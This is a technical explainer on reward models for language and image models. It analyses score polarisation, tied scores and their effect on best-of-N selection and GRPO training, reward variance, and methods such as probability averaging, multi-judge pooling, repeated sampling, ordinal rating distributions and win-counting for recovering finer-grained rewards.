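A small extra reward encourages correctly formatted output. GRPO then calculates advantages across all 16 evaluations together. Song and colleagues had earlier trained a text scorer by comparing a group of evaluations of the chosen response with a group for the rejected one.

For a smaller example, suppose each image is evaluated four times. The chosen image gets 8, 7, 6 and 5, the rejected one gets 7.5, 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5, and the margin is 0.5. The averages are 6.5 and 6.0. An evaluation of the chosen image gets a reward of 1 if its score is above 6.5, as the 8 and the 7 are. An evaluation of the rejected image gets a reward of 1 if its score is below 6.0, as the 5.5 and the 4.5 are. Those four evaluations get an advantage of +1, and the others get −1. The 8 gets the same reward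 as the 7, so the model has no direct incentive to choose the more extreme score.

Later in training, the chosen image might get scores between 7 and 7.5 and the rejected one scores between 5.5 and 6. Every evaluation then gets a reward of 1, so all the advantages are zero and the pair stops affecting the preference part of training. A Bradley–Terry-style reward would keep pushing the scores towards 10 and 0.

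The margin in PD-GRPO has nearly the opposite effect to the margin in Llama 2's loss. PD-GRPO stops widening the gap between two scores once it reaches the margin, whereas Llama 2's margin made the model widen the gap further, with no stopping point. Bai and colleagues set the margin to 0.05 for image generation, on scores normalised before the comparison, and to zero for image editing.

Some pressure remains because individual evaluations vary. If the chosen image's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, their average must be about 2.5 points above the rejected image's average for 98% of them to clear a half-point margin. The model can also satisfy the rule by scoring more consistently. The final gap therefore depends on both the margin and how noisy the scores are.

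| Test | After training on graded scores | After PD-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI-T2I, ties dropped | 70.1% | 71.2% |
| GenAI-T2I, half credit | 67.7% | 68.4% |
| MMRB2 image generation, ties dropped | 65.8% | 67.9% |
| MMRB2 image generation, half credit | 62.8% | 63.9% |
| MMRB2 image editing | 53.0% | 58.2% |
| EditReward-ERB, image editing | 67.8% | 71.3% |

PD-GRPO improved accuracy on every test, by about one point on image generation when ties get half credit and by more on image editing. The original Qwen model scored only 30.9% on MMRB2's editing pairs, so ties probably count as errors there, and a lower tie rate could explain part of the larger gain. The table compares PD-GRPO with the model before any training on preference pairs, so it is good evidence that this training helped, but it can't show that PD-GRPO ranks images better than the Bradley–Terry version would.

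PD-GRPO also seems to have left the tie rate on image generation almost unchanged. The accuracies imply that the model trained on graded scores tied on roughly 12% of GenAI-T2I pairs and 19% of MMRB2 pairs, and the published rates after PD-GRPO are 12.2% and 20.7%. Nearly all of the drop from the original model's 40.9% and 56.6% therefore came from training on graded scores. PD-GRPO added information from preferences without destroying those finer scores.

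### What limits polarisation in practice

Disagreement between annotators gives the gap a finite target. If a share q of annotators prefers one response, the loss over all their labels is lowest at

best gap = log(q / (1 − q)).

When 73% of labels favour the same response in a pair, the best gap between the two responses' scores is 1.0. The best gap is 2.2 at 90% agreement and 4.6 at 99%, and it goes to infinity only when the labels are unanimous. The exact-probability labels that Liu, Pan and colleagues tested set a target gap of this kind for each pair.

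When each pair has only one label, that label can't show any disagreement, so a model that memorised each label separately would push the scores of even mislabelled pairs to the extremes. Shared parameters usually prevent this, because the model scores similar responses in similar ways. If nine of ten similar pairs are labelled in favour of the clearer answer, the model can't easily widen the score gap on those nine without increasing the loss on the tenth. The best shared gap is again 2.2. This protection weakens as the model grows or trains on the same pairs more often, since both make exceptions easier to memorise.

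Stopping training early gives the model less time to widen score gaps that are already large. Meta trained Llama 2's reward models for one pass because longer training could overfit. Bai and colleagues trained for three passes and kept the version that did best on validation. For the preference stage, validation used 300 pairs that the earlier model had ranked wrongly. Choosing a version by accuracy alone may not prevent polarisation, because accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Plotting the scores of held-out responses at each saved version would show two clusters as they form.

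Regularisation can limit the scores even when every label agrees, for example by adding a penalty of λ times the sum of the two squared scores. For a single pair with λ = 0.01, the best scores are about 1.7 and −1.7, a gap of 3.4. With λ = 0.1, the gap is 1.6. The score-centring penalty that Hong and colleagues printed sets no such limit, because scores at opposite extremes average zero. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a regularised Bradley–Terry fit to score a coding agent's attempts at a task from comparisons between them. Without regularisation, an attempt that won all its comparisons would have no finite best score. The method then standardises, centres and bounds the scores before using them as rewards.

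In reinforcement learning, a penalty for moving away from the starting model has a similar effect. The Thinking Reward Model started from graded scores, so this penalty favours keeping them. Bai and colleagues set its strength to 0.04 for image generation and 0.003 for image editing. They did not test how much of the protection against polarisation came from this penalty and how much from PD-GRPO's reward. Training with each kind of reward, with and without the penalty, would separate their effects.

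## What do repeated scores do to ranking and to reinforcement learning?

When a reward model gives two responses the same score, their order is random. This lowers accuracy on test pairs by an amount that is easy to calculate. In best-of-N, ties matter mainly when they are for the highest score. In GRPO, the worst case is when every response in a group gets the same score, because the policy then learns nothing from that group.

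### The highest accuracy that coarse scores allow

Suppose a reward model orders all responses correctly but sorts them into only a few levels. If a share p_k of responses falls in level k, two responses drawn independently tie with probability Σ p_k². The model ranks every other pair correctly, so with half credit for ties

highest accuracy = 1 − ½ Σ p_k².

| Shares of responses at each level | Pairs that tie | Highest accuracy |
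|---|---|---|
| Ten equal levels | 10% | 95% |
| 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 38% | 81% |
| Two equal levels | 50% | 75% |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 | 52% | 74% |

The last row has twice as many levels as the one above it but a slightly lower ceiling, because most responses share one score. Given the tie rates that Gondara and colleagues measured on random pairs, accuracy can be at most 71–75% for accept-or-reject verdicts, 85–88% for a five-point scale and 93–95% for a scale from 0 to 100. Real accuracy is lower, since no model orders responses perfectly.

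Benchmark pairs are not independent draws, so a model can score above or below these ceilings. If every pair contains one clearly good response and one clearly bad one, two levels are enough for 100%. When the two responses in each pair are similar in quality, ties are more common than the formula predicts.

### Ties at the top in best-of-N

Best-of-N keeps only one response, so ties among poor responses don't affect the result. But if half of all responses get the top score, about eight in a sample of 16 will tie for first place, and the system has to pick one of them arbitrarily. Its chance of picking the best response is then about one in eight, compared with one in sixteen if it chose at random from all 16.

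Sampling more responses doesn't help. If quality follows a bell curve and the better half of responses gets the top score, the chosen response is on average 0.80 standard deviations better than a typical one, whether 16 or 1,000 are sampled. A perfect ordering would raise that to 1.77 standard deviations with 16 responses and about 3.2 with 1,000. If only the best tenth of responses got the top score, the limit would rise to about 1.75. A reward model for best-of-N therefore needs to distinguish most finely among the best responses, where lenient models tend to repeat scores.

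Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the harm from repeated scores using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100, and stored reference scores served as a proxy for true quality. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. If it had used 20 scores equally often and independently, only 5% of pairs would have tied.

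Choosing the highest-scoring response captured 21% of the improvement that always choosing the best one would have brought over choosing at random. Landesberg reports that two or more responses tied for the top score in 99% of prompts, so the scores must have helped mainly by ruling out weaker responses. For example, if four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and all get the same score, choosing among them at random gives an expected quality of 0.74 instead of 0.90.

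GPT-5's scores looked better by a more common measure. Their correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 across all prompts and responses, but 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores, and these don't help in choosing among answers to one prompt.

Ties explain only part of the poor result. GPT-5's accuracy was 55% when ties counted as half correct. When it gave two responses different scores, it ordered them correctly 68% of the time, so breaking every tie just as reliably would have raised its accuracy to only about 68%.

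GPT-5 could detect differences between many of the responses it had scored equally. In a separate test, Landesberg took 3,662 pairs of responses with equal GPT-5 scores but different reference scores, and asked GPT-5 to compare the two responses directly. It chose one of them 98% of the time, and 78.5% of those choices were right.

Arbitrary choices between tied responses may matter less when the chosen responses become training data. Gondara and colleagues used one judge's scores to pick the best response to each prompt, breaking ties at random, and then kept between 10% and 50% of these picks. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on each selection. The larger selections usually produced better models than random data did, but no scoring format beat another under more than one of the four judges that evaluated the results.

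Accept-or-reject verdicts, which tie most often, did worse than the five-point scale in all 12 comparisons and worse than the 0-to-100 scale in 11. The gaps were small, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3 to 5 percentage points in win rate. Ties may therefore have done some harm, but too little to confirm with this experiment.

### When a whole group gets the same score

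GRPO gives each of the G responses in a group the advantage (r − μ) / σ, where r is the response's score and μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If all the scores are equal, r − μ and σ are both zero. Software usually adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing zero by zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores of the G responses it generated.

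If each of the policy's responses to a prompt independently gets score k with probability p_k, the chance that all G responses in a group get the same score is Σ p_k^G. For groups of eight, if 90% of responses get one score and 10% get another, that chance is 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸, or about 43%.

| Shares at each level | Pairs that tie | Uniform groups of 8 | Uniform groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
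| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 | 52% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 82% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 98% | 92% | 85% |

A tie rate around 50% lowers accuracy a lot but produces few uniform groups, which become common only when one score dominates. The shares in the table are for a single prompt, so groups can still be uniform even when scores are well spread across all prompts.

Even a flawless reward can give every response in a group the same score. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used a model's solve rates on 215,608 maths problems to calculate that eight attempts at a problem would be all right or all wrong 44% of the time. In those groups the identical rewards are accurate, because the problem is too easy or too hard for the policy. A coarse reward model, however, may give identical scores to responses that differ considerably in quality.

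### The size of a difference disappears

If a group contains seven responses with a score of 9 and one with a score of 10, the average is 9.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the 9s get an advantage of −0.38 and the 10 gets 2.65. If the 9s were 1s instead, the average would fall to 2.125 and the standard deviation would rise to 2.98, but the advantages would still be −0.38 and 2.65. GRPO therefore encourages a response that is one point better than the rest as strongly as one that is nine points better.

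This happens in every group with only two distinct scores. As *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes, the advantages then depend only on the fraction of responses that get each score. If k of the G responses get the higher score, the advantages are

higher score: √((G − k) / k); lower score: −√(k / (G − k)).

When a GRPO group has three or more distinct scores, their relative spacing still affects the advantages, but their scale does not. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give the same advantages as 30, 20, 10 and 0. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues want differences in reward to be proportional to differences in quality. GRPO can preserve this proportionality within a group but not between groups.

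Rounding also changes which responses GRPO encourages. The first column of the table shows a reward model's scores for four responses, which round to three 7s and an 8.

| Score | Advantage | Rounded score | Advantage after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 | 1.17 | 8 | 1.73 |
| 7.4 | 0.65 | 7 | −0.58 |
| 7.0 | −0.39 | 7 | −0.58 |
| 6.6 | −1.43 | 7 | −0.58 |

The second-best response is nearly as good as the best, but after rounding GRPO discourages it as strongly as the worst.

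Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies noise. Suppose eight equally good responses each have a 10% chance of getting a 10 instead of a 9. About 38% of such groups contain exactly one 10, and GRPO gives that response an advantage of 2.65. Similarly, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when a policy gradient divides by the standard deviation, the minimum error in its estimate grows in inverse proportion to the variance of the rewards.

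*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case from a task where a model recommends items and the reward for each item is the share of people who named it. If one list in a group contains an item named by one person out of 40 and the other lists contain no items that anyone named, that list gets the same advantage as it would if all 40 people had named the item. One training run with this reward became unstable, and its policy moved very far from the starting model. Another run, which used a different model and controlled list length, trained normally, so the paper treats this amplification as a worst case.

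A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by σ. The 10 then gets an advantage of 0.875 in a group of 9s and 7.875 in a group of 1s, which preserves the ninefold difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this change with a Bradley–Terry-style reward model and found that it improved both the quality and the variety of the policy's responses, but had little effect where rewards were sparse and free of noise. However, without this division, a reward model whose scores are all close together produces only small updates.

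### Discarding uniform groups

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, checks each answer to a maths problem and drops any group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. It keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. If uniform groups stayed in, they would take up places in the batch and weaken the average update.

Discarding uniform groups requires extra sampling. Filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many groups if 43% are uniform, and about 13 times as many if 92% are.

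In *DAPO*'s main experiment, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 42% on AIME 2024, a maths competition, before the team began discarding uniform groups and 50% afterwards. This was the last of several changes, so the gain's size may depend on the others. In a separate test on a baseline setup, discarding uniform groups let training reach the same performance faster. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, found that discarding groups made training require considerably more resources and held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75.

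The filter also changes which prompts the policy learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that very hard and very easy problems usually produce groups with uniform scores, so discarding those groups concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. It proposes sampling more responses to hard prompts instead. The extra samples would help when a good response is rare, but not when a reward model gives good and mediocre responses the same score.

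A developer using a coarse reward model could apply the same filter to any group of answers whose scores are all equal. This would avoid wasted updates, but it can't restore the distinctions that the scores have lost. If the reward model gives a 9 to every competent answer, training would increasingly exclude the prompts that the policy answers competently, even if some of those answers are much better than others.

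### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

Scores can also be too close together without being equal. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues study reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled responses. Reward variance depends on which responses the policy tends to write, so the same reward model can have high variance with one policy and low variance with another.

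In a simplified policy, training pushes each response up or down by its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. For example, the policy might be equally likely to write a good, a mediocre or a bad response.

| Reward model | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Accuracy | Push towards the good response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly accurate | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.0033 |
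| Less accurate | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.167 |

The second model ranks the bad response above the mediocre one, but it pushes the policy towards the good response 50 times as hard.

Razin and colleagues prove that slow learning is unavoidable when reward variance is low. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

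Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own scores. The proof shows that low variance limits how fast gradients can grow, as well as making them small at first. Without that limit, small gradients might grow quickly once training began.

They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. In the proof, the inaccurate model trains the policy quickly because it gives a high score to one good response that the policy can already write. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response. Best-of-N, by contrast, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

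In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues used RLOO to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters for up to six passes through its prompts. They treated the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" quality of responses. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs of the policy's own responses, and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing their variance.

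| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Policies trained on the compressed model improved in true quality much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate models. Early in training, one of the less accurate models even gave better results than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true quality of policies trained on imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could fall. Reward variance is therefore a better guide to the speed of early learning than to the best result a policy can reach.

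After one pass, the increase in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with a simple average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94. These correlations appear to come from six reward models, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the 0.83 runs from 0.07 to 0.98. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rose together, so only the artificially compressed model separates the two. The experiment shows that low variance can slow training, but not how often it does so with ordinary reward models.

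High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with published reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and the scores it gave rose the most during training. But it was inaccurate, and the true quality of the responses did not rise to match. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that variance among equally good responses is harmful.

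Repeated scores can still have high variance if they cluster at the two extremes. A model trained on them can quickly learn to tell good responses from bad ones, but it learns nothing about the differences between responses in the same cluster.

The theorem about slow learning describes training without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If a reward model's scores are all compressed by the same factor, the division cancels the compression and the advantages stay the same. But the division also magnifies any noise in the scores, which may hinder learning instead. Razin and colleagues similarly note that multiplying all the rewards by a constant raises their variance but can also amplify the noise in the updates. Doing so did not change their results in preliminary tests.

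### Does keeping the scores spread out improve the policy?

Bai and colleagues trained the image-editing model SenseNova-U1.5 with a version of GRPO for image generators, once with their own Thinking Reward Model and once with EditScore-72B, using the same settings. By step 300, the standard deviation of the scores within each group had fallen by 14.9% with the Thinking Reward Model and by 50.5% with EditScore.

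| Test | Before training | EditScore-72B | Thinking Reward Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImgEdit | 4.30 | 4.51 | 4.52 |
| GEdit-Bench, English | 8.20 | 8.31 | 8.33 |
| GEdit-Bench, Chinese | 8.19 | 8.37 | 8.34 |

Both reward models improved the policy by almost the same amount. Bai and colleagues argue that a wider spread of scores gives GRPO more informative differences, but in this comparison it did not visibly improve final quality. The Thinking Reward Model's practical advantage here is its smaller size, since it matched a model with eight times as many parameters.

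GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain the result, because the advantages would have stayed about the same if EditScore's scores moved closer together but kept their relative spacing. Some narrowing is also likely as a policy improves, because its worst outputs become rarer and the remaining outputs are themselves more alike. The percentages compare each reward model only with its own starting point, so they don't show which had the wider spread at step 300.

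Halving the spread would matter more if it came from a growing number of groups whose responses all get the same score, or if most of the remaining differences were random variation. Bai and colleagues report neither figure. A developer who sees the spread narrowing could count these uniform groups and score some of the same responses twice. If the groups still contain different scores and the responses rank in much the same order the second time, the narrower spread is probably harmless under GRPO.

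## Can finer scores be recovered from a model that gives coarse ones?

A model that gives coarse scores can often make finer distinctions. A developer can recover them by reading the probabilities the model assigns to each possible score, sampling the score several times, training the model to give a distribution over ratings, or turning comparisons into scores. All of these methods reduce ties, but that doesn't show the new scores are informative, because adding random numbers would reduce ties too. A better test is whether the new scores put previously tied responses in the right order more than half the time. Overall accuracy also works if ties get half credit.

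### Averaging over the score probabilities

Instead of keeping only the likeliest rating, a developer can average all the permitted ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

score = Σ k × p(k),

where p(k) is the probability of rating k, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the permitted ratings add up to 1. In the football example, both responses have the same likeliest rating, but their averages differ.

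| Response | Chance of 6 | Chance of 7 | Chance of 8 | Likeliest rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 5% | 55% | 40% | 7 | 7.35 |
| England | 40% | 55% | 5% | 7 | 6.65 |

The average needs almost no extra computation, since the model calculates the probabilities anyway. But the developer needs access to those probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the average rating beat the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges, two benchmarks and several ways of prompting. The table shows their RewardBench results for judges that rated each response separately on a scale of 1 to 9, with half credit for ties.

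| Judge | Likeliest, no explanation | Average, no explanation | Likeliest, after explanation | Average, after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

When the model gives no explanation with its score, nearly all of the gain comes from breaking ties correctly. GPT-4o ties in 17% of comparisons, and breaking those ties with 72% accuracy instead of 50% adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points of the 4.0-point gain. The same calculation accounts for 6.7 of Llama's 7.1 points.

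The extra detail in the averages eventually stops helping. Wang, Zhang and Choi also rounded the averages to whole numbers and checked the pairs that then tied. On the nine-point scale, 16% of GPT-4o's pairs tied after rounding, and the unrounded averages ranked 67% of them correctly. On a 99-point scale, only 3% tied, and the unrounded averages ranked 53% of those correctly, which is close to guessing. That figure is based on about 90 pairs, so the true value could be anywhere from 42% to 64%. For Llama, 7% of pairs tied on the 99-point scale and the unrounded averages ranked 61% of them correctly, so even differences of less than one point carried some information.

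Averaging helps less when the judge explains its rating first, because the average is then close to the most likely rating. All four judges did best with the average and no explanation, although the difference was small for GPT-4o.

Reward models may still benefit from reasoning. The judges above wrote only a brief explanation, and smaller judges needed one when picking the better of two responses. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write a critique before its score, and a version trained to give only the score was 2.4 points less accurate. They did not compare either version with an average over the score probabilities.

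### A longer scale and both orders

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines averaging with a longer scale. The judge rates a response on a scale of up to 100 points. The method averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, and converts the result back to the original five-point range. The printed formula normalises the probabilities in a way that would push nearly every score towards the middle of the scale, but this is probably a notational error, because the accompanying text describes the usual procedure.

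The main measure is how often the scores a judge gives two responses separately conflict with its verdict when it compares them directly. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, conflicts fell from 23.32% of pairs to 14.89%. This is weaker evidence than Wang, Zhang and Choi's tie test, because equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison picks a winner. Breaking those ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts.

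TrustJudge also uses probabilities to settle contradictory verdicts in pairwise judging. Suppose the judge gives the Spain response a 90% chance of being better when it comes first, but only 40% when it comes second. These verdicts conflict, so they would usually count as a tie. TrustJudge adds the probabilities from both orders, which gives Spain 1.3 and England 0.7, so Spain wins. This takes no more computation than the usual check in both orders.

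The share of response groups with circular or otherwise contradictory preferences fell from 15.22% to 4.40%. Random tie-breaking is unlikely to explain the drop, because tossing a coin for each of the three comparisons among three responses produces a cycle a quarter of the time. The probabilities therefore seem to reflect a consistent preference, though a consistent bias, such as favouring longer responses, would also reduce cycles.

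### Pooling several judges

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, combine the probabilities of six judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters. A small network, trained on human scores, decides how much weight w each judge gets for each response. The method multiplies the judges' probabilities together,

pooled probability of k ∝ Π p_j(k)^(w_j / T),

and averages over the result. The constant T is 0.7, which makes the pooled distribution sharper.

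Across ten combinations of dataset and rating scale, the pooled scores had an average rank correlation of 0.383 with human scores, compared with 0.304 when the judges were weighted equally and 0.341 for the best single judge in each combination. With six more combinations added, the pooled scores beat the best single judge by 0.039, a statistically significant difference. They beat a simpler method, which keeps each judge's weight fixed across responses, by 0.025, which could be due to chance.

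Much of the benefit may be available without the full distributions. The correlation was 0.263 when the network received only each judge's most likely rating, and 0.367 when it also received each judge's average rating. Adding other summaries of the probabilities raised the correlation by only 0.011 more.

Multiplying probabilities gives a single bad judge a lot of influence. Suppose five judges each consider a 7 three times as likely as a 6, and a sixth considers a 6 five hundred times as likely as a 7. With equal weights, the five together favour the 7 by 3⁵, or 243 to 1, so the sixth outweighs them all. Liu and colleagues saw this happen on translation quality, where the correlation was only 0.04 with all six judges but rose to 0.16 after they kept the best two and retrained the network.

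Pooling also can't remove mistakes that the judges share. If the judges' errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging m judges leaves this fraction of the variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ) / m.

Liu and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.78 between the six judges' errors. By this formula, averaging all six removes only about 19% of the error variance, and even an unlimited number of judges with equally correlated errors would remove only 22%. Six judges also need six times as many model runs as one, although developers can save the outputs and reuse them.

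### Sampling the score several times

A developer can keep the written reasoning and still get finer scores by running the reward model several times on the same response and averaging the results. If 70% of the critiques the model might write about the Spain response are favourable, the average over many runs approaches 0.7. With eight runs, the typical error is still √(0.7 × 0.3 / 8), or about 0.16.

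Song and colleagues tested averaging multiple samples from their 32-billion-parameter model. Two samples cut the tie rate from 8.2% to 2.3%, and eight cut it to 0.47%. Accuracy across their benchmarks rose from 77.2% to 79.6% with two samples and to 81.4% with eight.

The rise in accuracy is the real evidence that averaging recovers finer scores, because Song and colleagues give ties half credit, so breaking ties at random would not raise accuracy on average. Ties would fall even if the scores were random, since averages of several numbers seldom match exactly. The last column of the table shows the most that breaking ties could add to accuracy, which is half the original tie rate.

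| Benchmark | Ties, one sample | Accuracy, one sample | Accuracy, eight samples | Gain in points | Most that breaking ties could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 5.1% | 79.6% | 84.8% | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| JudgeBench | 9.0% | 74.6% | 77.7% | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| RewardBench | 5.0% | 87.3% | 91.2% | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| PPE, human preference | 11.3% | 64.3% | 66.1% | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| PPE, correctness | 10.4% | 70.0% | 77.3% | 7.3 | 5.2 |

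On three of the five tests, the gain from averaging is larger than perfect tie-breaking could explain, so averaging must also have corrected pairs that a single sample ranked wrongly. On human preferences, breaking the ties with about 66% accuracy would account for the whole gain.

The compute required grows in proportion to the number of samples, but the returns diminish, and two samples bring more than half the improvement of eight. Other models may gain less. Song and colleagues report that, averaged over PPE and RewardBench, DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter generative reward model gained 2.2 points from 32 samples, while their own model gained 4.2 from eight.

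Repeated sampling may also help when training a policy. Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.9% on parts of MMLU-Pro before training. It reached 54.0% when trained with one score per response and 56.6% with four. Less noisy rewards could explain the extra 2.6 points, although some of the gain could be chance variation between the two training runs.

### Training a model to give a distribution over ratings

OPRM, the model from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, learns to assign a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. It scores each response in one forward pass and writes no critique, so it should take about as much compute to run as a scalar-head model. The scale stops at 9 because many language models split the number 10 into two tokens.

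OPRM learns from ordinary preference pairs. Training raises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response:

P(chosen preferred) = Σᵢ p_chosen(i) × Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ p_rejected(j).

The inner sum is the chance that the rejected response gets a rating below i. For the football pair, a 7 for Spain beats only England's 6, and an 8 beats England's 6 or 7. The probability that Spain's rating is higher is therefore 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.95, or 0.60. The ratings tie with probability 0.34, and England's is higher with probability 0.06. The loss is −log 0.60, or 0.51. Ties don't count as wins, so training discourages them.

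OPRM predicts a distribution over nine ratings and uses the average as a response's score. Using the most likely rating instead lowered performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, which the paper attributes mainly to ties. A Bradley–Terry version built on the same Qwen model was 1.1 to 2.1 points less accurate than OPRM. A distribution over nine ratings can therefore rank responses at least as well as a continuous score, but the advantage is small.

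The paper also analyses what its loss does to the ratings. Moving a small amount of probability ε from rating k to k + 1 for the chosen response changes the preference probability by

change = ε × p_rejected(k).

This is never negative, so raising the chosen response's ratings never hurts, and neither does lowering the rejected response's ratings. The paper concludes that training pushes chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1, the same direction as the polarisation seen with Bradley–Terry training.

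But under this formula, the push toward the extremes can weaken or disappear. Moving one percentage point of Spain's probability from 7 to 8 adds 0.0055 to the preference probability, because England has a 55% chance of a 7. Moving it from 8 to 9 adds only 0.0005. If Spain were certain to get a 6 and England a 5, the preference probability would already be 1 and the push would be zero. Extreme ratings are therefore only one way to minimise the loss. In practice every rating keeps a little probability, so some push remains, but the analysis can't show how far real scores will move.

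A variant of OPRM adds labels for absolute quality and uses them during training to steer bad responses towards ratings of 1 to 3, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and good ones towards 7 to 9. When the two responses in a pair have different labels, a simple version of this rule stops pushing them apart within their bands. The paper's final version restores that push.

The variant moved scores towards the two ends of the scale on 100 excellent and 100 poor responses chosen by experts. The paper describes this as an improvement, and it may be one for such clear cases. But the test contained no middling responses, so it can't show whether the variant still distinguishes a good response from an excellent one. The labels made little difference to benchmark accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2% without them and 73.9% with them.

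### Turning comparisons into rewards

A pairwise reward model doesn't score responses individually, so *RRC* counts wins instead. Wang and colleagues sample eight responses to each prompt and give each response 0.1 points for each of the other seven it beats, so rewards can range from 0 to 0.7. In another version, a fixed model writes eight reference responses, called anchors, in advance, and each sampled response earns 0.1 points for each anchor it beats.

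A reward model's verdicts on pairs of responses can form a cycle. Suppose it judges each pair eight times, preferring A to B by 7 votes to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. Each response wins one pair, so counting wins produces a three-way tie. *RRC* resolves cycles with the Kemeny rule, which picks the order that agrees with the most votes. The order A, B, C agrees with 7 + 6 + 3 = 16 of the 24 votes, more than any other.

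Checking every possible order takes too long for large groups, so the method accepts the verdict with the widest margin, then the next widest, and skips any verdict that would complete a cycle. Here it accepts A over B and B over C, and ignores the narrow preference for C over A. The rewards for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Leaving out this step lowered results on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, by 0.6 points with a small reward model and 1.9 with a larger one.

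Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train a Llama-3.1-8B policy with each kind of reward. The reward models also had 8 billion parameters and learned from the same preference pairs. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 measure how often a judge prefers the policy's responses to those of an older GPT-4 model.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 6.4% | – |
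| Scalar-head score | 33.2% | 7.4% | 8.2 hours |
| Probability of beating one reference | 35.8% | 7.8% | 10.5 hours |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 9.0% | 13.2 hours |
| Wins within the group, eight votes | 40.0% | 10.4% | 15.2 hours |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% | 10.6 hours |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3% | 11.2% | 11.8 hours |

The paper's main gains are from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2. The 8.0% comes from a version of the probability reward without written reasoning. Both gains are measured against a single judgement, while the improved method uses anchors and eight votes, so part of each gain comes from extra computation. With one vote, anchors still add 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. The 3.2-point gain on Arena-Hard v2 is less certain because that test has only 500 prompts.

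The training times are hard to reconcile with the number of comparisons. Comparing eight responses with one another takes 28 comparisons and comparing each with eight anchors takes 64, yet the anchor version trained faster. For a group of eight responses, anchors save comparisons only if there are three or fewer anchors. Generating the anchors in advance saves work during training but doesn't reduce the number of comparisons.

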